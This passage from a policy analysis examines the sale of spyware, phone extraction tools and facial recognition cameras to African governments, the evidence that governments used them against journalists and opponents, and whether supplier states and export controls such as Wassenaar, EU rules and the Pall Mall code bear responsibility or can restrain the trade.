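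The most striking claim came from an interviewee who said that his phone was clean before his detention and infected with spyware afterwards. "Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa" gives only his word for this, and a published forensic analysis would have been far more useful. It acknowledges that blaming the state involves inference, but considers this justified because NSO Group employees have admitted training Ghanaian officials to use Pegasus, and because some journalists, activists and opposition members say they were targets. The second reason adds little, since it rests on the same kind of suspicion as the interviews. NSO denies that Pegasus ever became operational in Ghana. The purchase itself isn't in doubt, and Tech Labari reports that former officials went to jail for their part in it.

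Appiah-Adjei is less cautious about internet interception. She told Ghana Business News that it must be in use because Ghanaian law obliges internet providers to install the equipment. But she and Oladapo write in their chapter that there is no evidence that Ghana has bought any. The legal requirement shows what the state wants, but providers may not have complied.

The best documented use of a purchased tool against a journalist comes from Botswana, where the police themselves named the products they used. In an affidavit, the police forensic laboratory said officers had examined a detained journalist's phone with Cellebrite's extraction device and a program from the American company AccessData. CPJ reviewed the affidavit, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) carries CPJ's account. Neither product is spyware, however, and the police already had the phone.

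The leading example for facial recognition is Uganda, where Roberts writes that police used Huawei's software to target hundreds of supporters of the opposition politician Bobi Wine for arrest. He doesn't separate the people the software identified from those the police found by other means, so the number is a poor measure of what the cameras achieved. According to Inter Press Service, the 2026 study found that Mozambique has put smart cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated, and that government critics in Zimbabwe fear that facial recognition targets them. The location of the Mozambican cameras is suspicious, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had compared it with crime rates there.

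Fear of surveillance is easier to document than surveillance itself. Four of the five Ghanaian interviewees delayed or rethought projects because they believed they were being watched, and one started meeting his sources in person. Emmanuel Dogbevi, who edits Ghana Business News, told CPJ that many sources already hesitated to speak to him. These accounts of changed behaviour could be accurate even if the people giving them were wrong about Pegasus. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but a government can discourage critics with equipment it rarely or never uses.

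### Two objections to facial recognition

Roberts objects that facial recognition makes mistakes and that governments use it against their opponents. More accurate software would cause fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also make dissidents easier to find.

In his article for the Institute of Development Studies, Roberts writes that facial recognition software produces many false matches, disproportionately for people with black or brown skin, because of bias in the data. He points to San Francisco, which banned police use of the technology in 2019. The concern is reasonable, since software trained mainly on lighter faces tends to make more errors on darker ones. But the ban doesn't show how often the software makes errors, and the software has improved since 2019. Roberts gives no error rates for the Huawei system in Accra, which are needed to judge how serious the problem is there.

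Racial bias in facial recognition would also have a different effect in Ghana than in an American city, where it leads police to pursue black residents more often than white ones. Nearly everyone who passes a camera in Accra is black, so the same bias would produce more false alerts across the whole population. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, doubling the rate of wrong matches would cut the share of correct alerts from about 8 per cent to about 4 per cent.

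Roberts also recommends a human operator who can override the system. A careful operator would catch some mistakes but wouldn't help a protester whom the software had identified correctly. Roberts's complaint about the Ugandan system is that it found Bobi Wine's supporters, and he doesn't suggest that it confused them with other people. According to the South China Morning Post, the 2026 study similarly said that governments frequently turned systems sold for public safety against peaceful opponents.

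Inadequate regulation is a stronger objection to facial recognition than discrimination by skin colour, because better engineering can't fix it. Roberts weakens this objection by advising against the technology until there is adequate regulation "or" it no longer discriminates by skin colour. Taken literally, that would allow perfectly accurate cameras in a country with no privacy safeguards. Morocco's data protection commission gave sounder reasons, privacy and human rights, for its moratorium on facial recognition. The moratorium lapsed, and in August 2022 Morocco began seeking bids for a system at Rabat-Salé airport.

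### The case for public safety

Huawei says its systems exist for public safety, and the governments that buy them say much the same. In December 2025, Ghana's president, John Mahama, announced another 60,000 cameras. He argued that the police could no longer rely on traditional methods alone, according to ModernGhana's *Ghana Doubles Down on Technology and Infrastructure to Fortify National Security* (2025).

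The police have a good argument for some of these tools. Maame Yaa Tiwaa Addo-Danquah, a former head of criminal investigations in Ghana, told CPJ that a suspect's phone can identify an accomplice the suspect refuses to name. Even Abugri accepted that governments sometimes need to search devices, but he objected to searches of journalists' devices.

An individual search can produce evidence that a court can examine, but the benefit of thousands of street cameras is harder to establish because it depends on crimes that were prevented or that the police would not otherwise have solved. There is little independent evidence of that benefit. In her foreword to Roberts and Mare's book, Jane Duncan writes that governments typically offer little or no empirical evidence that surveillance has reduced crime or protected national security. The 2026 researchers found no compelling evidence of this in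 their eleven countries, and ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend* reports that experts doubt the effect of Nigeria's cameras on crime.

Ghana could produce better evidence of its cameras' effects with records it presumably already has. It went from 800 cameras to several thousand within a few years, so it must have switched them on in stages. Before paying for 60,000 more, the police could compare crime and conviction rates in districts that got cameras early with rates in similar districts that were still waiting for them.

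## Are supplier states responsible, and can export controls restrain the trade?

Jane Duncan makes the charge against supplier states most directly. In Roberts and Mare's book, she writes that governments are complicit in human rights abuses if they fail to restrain exports to countries that commit them. The argument behind the charge goes roughly like this:

1. Governments use surveillance tools in ways that breach rights guaranteed by their own constitutions and by international conventions.
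2. The companies that sell the tools, and the governments of the countries where those companies are based, know this or could find out.
3. The supplier governments license, finance or promote the sales anyway.
4. They therefore share responsibility for the abuses.

The breaches are well established in general, but researchers can rarely tie a particular abuse to a particular purchase, so they usually lack the evidence to call a supplier state complicit in a specific arrest. A supplier state can still be reckless in letting a dangerous tool go to a government with a bad record, even if nobody knows whom that government used it on.

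### Phone tools for the Moroccan police

The EU's support for the Moroccan police is a good test of supplier responsibility because the EU paid for the equipment. According to documents that Disclose (2022) and *Der Spiegel* obtained from EU institutions, the police received XRY, from the Swedish company MSAB, and Detective, from the American company Oxygen Forensics. XRY unlocks smartphones and reveals call records, locations and messages, including those on WhatsApp and Signal. Detective gets past a locked screen and retrieves data the owner has stored with Google, Apple or Microsoft. The money came from an EU border management programme for the Maghreb, which also paid for hardware and training.

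Sheombar and Klovig Skelton call this software spyware, but it seems to be a phone extraction tool, like Ghana's Cellebrite equipment. Border police could legitimately use it to find a people smuggler's contacts, but they could just as easily use it on a journalist. Whether the EU acted responsibly therefore depends on what it checked before paying for the software.

In October 2021, Privacy International and five other groups complained about the EU Trust Fund for Africa to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Commission manages the fund, which Computer Weekly reports has paid for projects in 26 African countries. The groups cited Niger as one example. During a crackdown on activists, the authorities there received surveillance drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a device that imitates a cell tower. According to Biometric Update's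 *EU slaps itself on wrist for surveillance tech transfer to Africa*, the Commission replied that neither the EU's financial rules nor the fund's guidelines legally required it to assess the effects on human rights.

The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found in November 2022 that the Commission couldn't show that it had "a coherent and structured approach" to assessing human rights impacts, as the complainants quote her in Scoop's *Surveillance Tech*. She recommended that officials present a human rights impact assessment with each project, along with measures to reduce the risks.

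O'Reilly's finding was about procedure, so it doesn't show that anyone misused the equipment. But it supports the claim that supplier governments could find out about the risks. The Commission had the means to investigate but thought it had no duty to. A year later, O'Reilly called on the EU's foreign service to give more weight to human rights in its civilian missions, according to Access Now.

### Pegasus and Israeli diplomacy

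Israel's involvement in the Pegasus trade was more deliberate. NSO Group needs export licences from the Ministry of Defence, so the Israeli government decides which countries may have the spyware. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton describe a "spyware diplomacy" in which Israel uses these licences to bargain with other governments. They argue that in Africa it has sought legitimacy, weaker solidarity with the Palestinians and allies against boycott campaigns. They also mention a suggestion that spyware helped Israel gain observer status at the African Union, but this is little more than conjecture.

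Morocco has long denied buying or using Pegasus, but in July 2026 a former member of its domestic intelligence service contradicted this. *Moroccan intelligence insider reveals widespread use of Pegasus hacking software* (Jones, Bautista and Mansouri, 2026) reports that the targets included journalists, human rights defenders, French politicians and Spanish cabinet ministers. A second, anonymous intelligence source confirmed that the service had obtained Pegasus through an intermediary company and targeted a journalist, according to OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*. Reporters also corroborated details about the intermediary, including its location and staff.

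Forbidden Stories' *Codename Morgan* identifies the intermediary as FSSYS Maroc and reports that someone had the job of supplying infiltration figures for invoicing. If so, someone in the sales chain was counting hacked phones. That doesn't prove that NSO or Israeli officials knew whose phones they were. But files leaked in 2015 had already shown the same intermediary acquiring Hacking Team's spyware for the same service, so anyone vetting the Moroccan customer had relevant evidence available. After journalists around the world published the Pegasus Project in July 2021, nobody licensing the spyware could plausibly claim to be unaware of the allegations.

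Supplier states seem to be responsible to different degrees. A government that approves spyware sales to win diplomatic favours is more responsible than one that pays for police equipment without checking the risks, and both are more responsible than one that merely hosts a lightly regulated company. China does much more than host the sellers, because its state banks lend the money for many of the camera systems.

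### Abolish, restrict or regulate?

"Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa" called for the abolition of "rights-violating surveillance technologies" and an end to funding for mass surveillance. It also recommended reforming surveillance law, raising public awareness of privacy rights and strengthening civil society. At the launch, Roberts called for less drastic measures, namely robust legal frameworks and export restrictions. A month later, in an article for the Institute of Development Studies, he wrote that governments should ban facial recognition until adequate safeguards were in place. He also wanted an independent body to publish annual reports on what governments buy and how they use it.

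In the book that followed in 2025, Sheombar and Klovig Skelton want supplier countries to require a licence and a human rights assessment for every export of surveillance technology. They also suggest sanctions, boycotts and lawsuits against manufacturers whose products are likely to be abused. They recommend that buyer countries pass clear surveillance laws, set up an independent watchdog and involve the public in making policy, and that citizens protect themselves with encryption.

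These demands partly conflict, because export licensing would allow some sales and abolition would stop them all. It is also unclear which technologies count as "rights-violating". If the test is court authorisation, as Roberts suggests, a phone extraction tool could pass it, but a network of cameras that identifies every passer-by could not. Requiring an assessment of each export would be easier to defend than a general ban, and the EU and Israeli cases suggest that it would address a real failing.

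### What the export rules cover

Roberts described the trade at the launch as a "wild west" in which suppliers ignore the few rules that exist. But the rules often require so little that a supplier can obey them and still sell to a repressive government.

The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, which Duncan calls a "toothless tiger". Its 42 member states maintain common lists of military and dual-use goods that need an export licence. Each state makes its own licensing decisions, and changes to the lists require consensus. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) explain that Wassenaar's guidance recommends weighing human rights before exporting conventional weapons, but not before exporting dual-use goods, the list that covers surveillance tools.

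Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has made agreement on new controls harder since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China and Israel aren't members, but Israel applies the arrangement's dual-use list through its own law, as do at least 21 other non-members.

The lists cover only two of the 2023 report's five categories. The table shows the position as of September 2025.

| Category | Specific controls on the Wassenaar and EU lists |
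|---|---|
| Internet interception | Some network surveillance systems, since 2013 |
| Mobile interception | Some phone interception equipment since 2012, systems that deliver or control spyware since 2013, and some phone extraction tools since 2019 |
| Social media monitoring | None |
| Safe city systems | None |
| Biometric identification | None |

The export controls don't cover street cameras with facial recognition. Bromley and Maletta say most states have refused to control such openly visible surveillance because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. That is a strange reason to exempt street cameras, though a broad rule on biometrics could affect the fingerprint readers that banks use. When the European Commission proposed adding biometric tools to the EU's controls, industry and some member states resisted. In July 2024, the US proposed a narrower rule for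 facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

The EU goes further than Wassenaar on paper. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, member states can require a licence even for an unlisted surveillance tool if it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The authorities can tell an exporter to apply, and an exporter whose own checks reveal this risk must notify them. But the clause applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it is poorly suited to visible street cameras. Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which an authority or an exporter had invoked it.

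American measures have focused more on particular companies. In November 2021, the US put NSO Group on its Entity List, so anyone sending the company controlled American technology needs a licence. In 2023 it added Intellexa and Cytrox, the companies behind the Predator spyware, and in 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on people and firms linked to Intellexa. American officials can also consider human rights when reviewing an export licence for any product.

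Bromley and Maletta report that observers widely believe these measures have significantly affected the targeted companies. The US was still refusing to take NSO off the list in May 2025, although the Trump administration had begun a review of export controls. The EU has instead used sanctions against countries, restricting exports of interception equipment to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia, but not to any African country.

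### How often do governments refuse a licence?

EU governments do turn down applications. The table adds up Bromley and Maletta's figures for the listed surveillance tools, excluding 2015 and 2018 because the two researchers found no total for refusals in those years.

| Year | Licences | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 139 | 17 | 11% |
| 2017 | 192 | 34 | 15% |
| 2019 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
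| 2020 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 applications | 37 | 13% of applications |

Officials seem to have been particularly wary of spyware. In 2017, they refused 13 licences for systems that deliver or control it and granted 16, while for phone interception equipment they refused 20 and granted 168. But the spyware category may include some tools for testing network security, so some of the 16 licences may not have been for supplying spyware to governments.

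The figures are a poor measure of how much surveillance the controls have prevented. One licence may cover a single device or a national system, and some companies probably don't apply when they expect a refusal. Only 14 member states supplied data for 2022. The totals also don't separate African customers from others.

EU governments reported only two licences or licence applications for phone extraction tools in 2021 and 2022 combined, although Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in the EU that make them. Many of these tools may fall below the technical thresholds on the control list, in which case companies can export them without a licence. The EU bought tools of this type for the Moroccan police.

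Governments have also approved some very questionable sales. Bromley and Maletta cite a 2022 report that Greece admitted licensing Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* describes a Bulgarian licence to export a phone-tracking system to Azerbaijan's foreign intelligence service. The licence remained valid until December 2023, after Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh.

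Part of the difficulty is that, in many countries, a company can challenge the refusal of an export licence in court, where the government may have to show that the product was likely to contribute to a serious violation. This is hard with surveillance tools because they are less directly linked to an arrest or a beating than a weapon is. Switzerland dealt with the problem in 2015 by requiring officials to refuse a licence if they have reason to believe the buyer will use the product for repression. In April 2025, the EU made a similar change to its criteria for arms exports, which member states must also consider when they license surveillance tools for security forces. They should now refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the product would "facilitate" internal repression, even if it wouldn't be used directly to carry it out.

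### Ghana and the Pall Mall code

With Wassenaar close to deadlock, some governments have tried to agree on standards elsewhere. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, and published a code of practice for states in April 2025. Governments that endorse the code promise to consider the risk of repression before licensing an export. They should allow sales only to a specific user for a defined and lawful purpose, and may impose financial and travel restrictions on people who misuse the tools.

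By September 2025, 26 states had endorsed the code, including the US and only one African state, Ghana. Ghana buys hacking tools but isn't known to export them, so its endorsement matters mainly for the code's commitments on using them. This is welcome from a government that once bought Pegasus, but the code is voluntary and doesn't cover Ghana's street cameras. A good first test would be whether Ghana discloses which of its earlier purchases its agencies still use.

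Israel hadn't endorsed the code, though its export decisions have probably mattered more for spyware in Africa than any other country's. Bromley and Maletta found that 11 of the world's 43 known spyware makers are there.

### Would restrictions reduce surveillance?

One objection to export controls, which has some force, is that if one country stops selling, another will take over. After the controls on spyware came in, the German company FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar. Companies can also let a foreign agency use spyware over the internet without sending the agency a copy, and governments haven't settled how licensing should apply to this. Duncan writes that if African governments can't get equipment for intercepting internet traffic, they will probably rely more on other forms of mass surveillance that are even less regulated.

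Buyers can replace some surveillance technologies more easily than others. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 companies that make covert surveillance tools, 95 per cent of them in countries that apply the Wassenaar list. Going by their table, the other 5 per cent are the ten Chinese companies. They warn that Chinese firms are harder to find in public sources, and a count of companies does not measure sales. Still, more than half of the spyware makers are in India, Israel and Italy, which all apply the list. If those three countries controlled exports more strictly, many buyers would have to settle for a worse product or a less reliable supplier.

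China already dominates the market for surveillance cameras, as Shinn notes, so European or American restrictions on facial recognition would mostly send the remaining customers to Chinese suppliers. The restrictions could still stop European and American companies from taking part. A seller isn't excused because somebody else would have made the sale, so a restriction can be morally right even if it has almost no effect on the number of cameras in Lusaka.

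Some critics also object that African governments face real threats and are entitled to choose their own tools. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Government Is Using Digital Technology to Repress Citizens*, the political scientist Chibuzo Achinivu writes that local conflict and development needs drive Nigeria's demand. Licensing sales to a named agency for a stated purpose would allow for those needs, unlike a general ban. A supplier that insists on court authorisation is often asking only for what the buyer's constitution already requires. Some purchases are also not entirely the buyer's own choice. The EU paid for Morocco's phone tools as part of its effort to control migration to Europe, which Sheombar and Klovig Skelton regard as a form of neocolonialism.

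Achinivu's research also suggests that a government's use of the technology depends more on the type of regime than on the supplier. Nigerian ministers and senior officials told Achinivu that they were replicating online the repression they used against street protests. If regime type does matter more, replacing a Chinese supplier with a French one would change little, but licensing officials could predict misuse from how a government treats protesters, which makes approving the sale harder to excuse. In allAfrica's account, Achinivu reports evidence that some suppliers teach buyers how to use the technology for repression, and wants international action to curb sales.

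Domestic law and courts probably matter more than export controls in the long run. An export licence applies only when a product crosses a border, so it cannot affect cameras already in use, whereas a local court can order a government to stop using them. Kenyan campaigners, for instance, challenged a national biometric ID scheme in court and won. But governments often ignore their own surveillance laws, as Roberts and colleagues found in 2021.

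Export controls can help domestic courts by producing evidence. A licence application lists the product, the buyer and the intended use, details that citizens of the buying country struggle to find out. In Nigeria, the campaign group SERAP has gone to court to demand transparency about surveillance contracts. Britain and Switzerland already publish enough about dual-use exports for researchers to identify licences for surveillance tools, although Britain's entries are vague about the products. If other supplier states published their licences in useful detail, groups like SERAP could learn what their governments had bought even when those governments refused to tell them.
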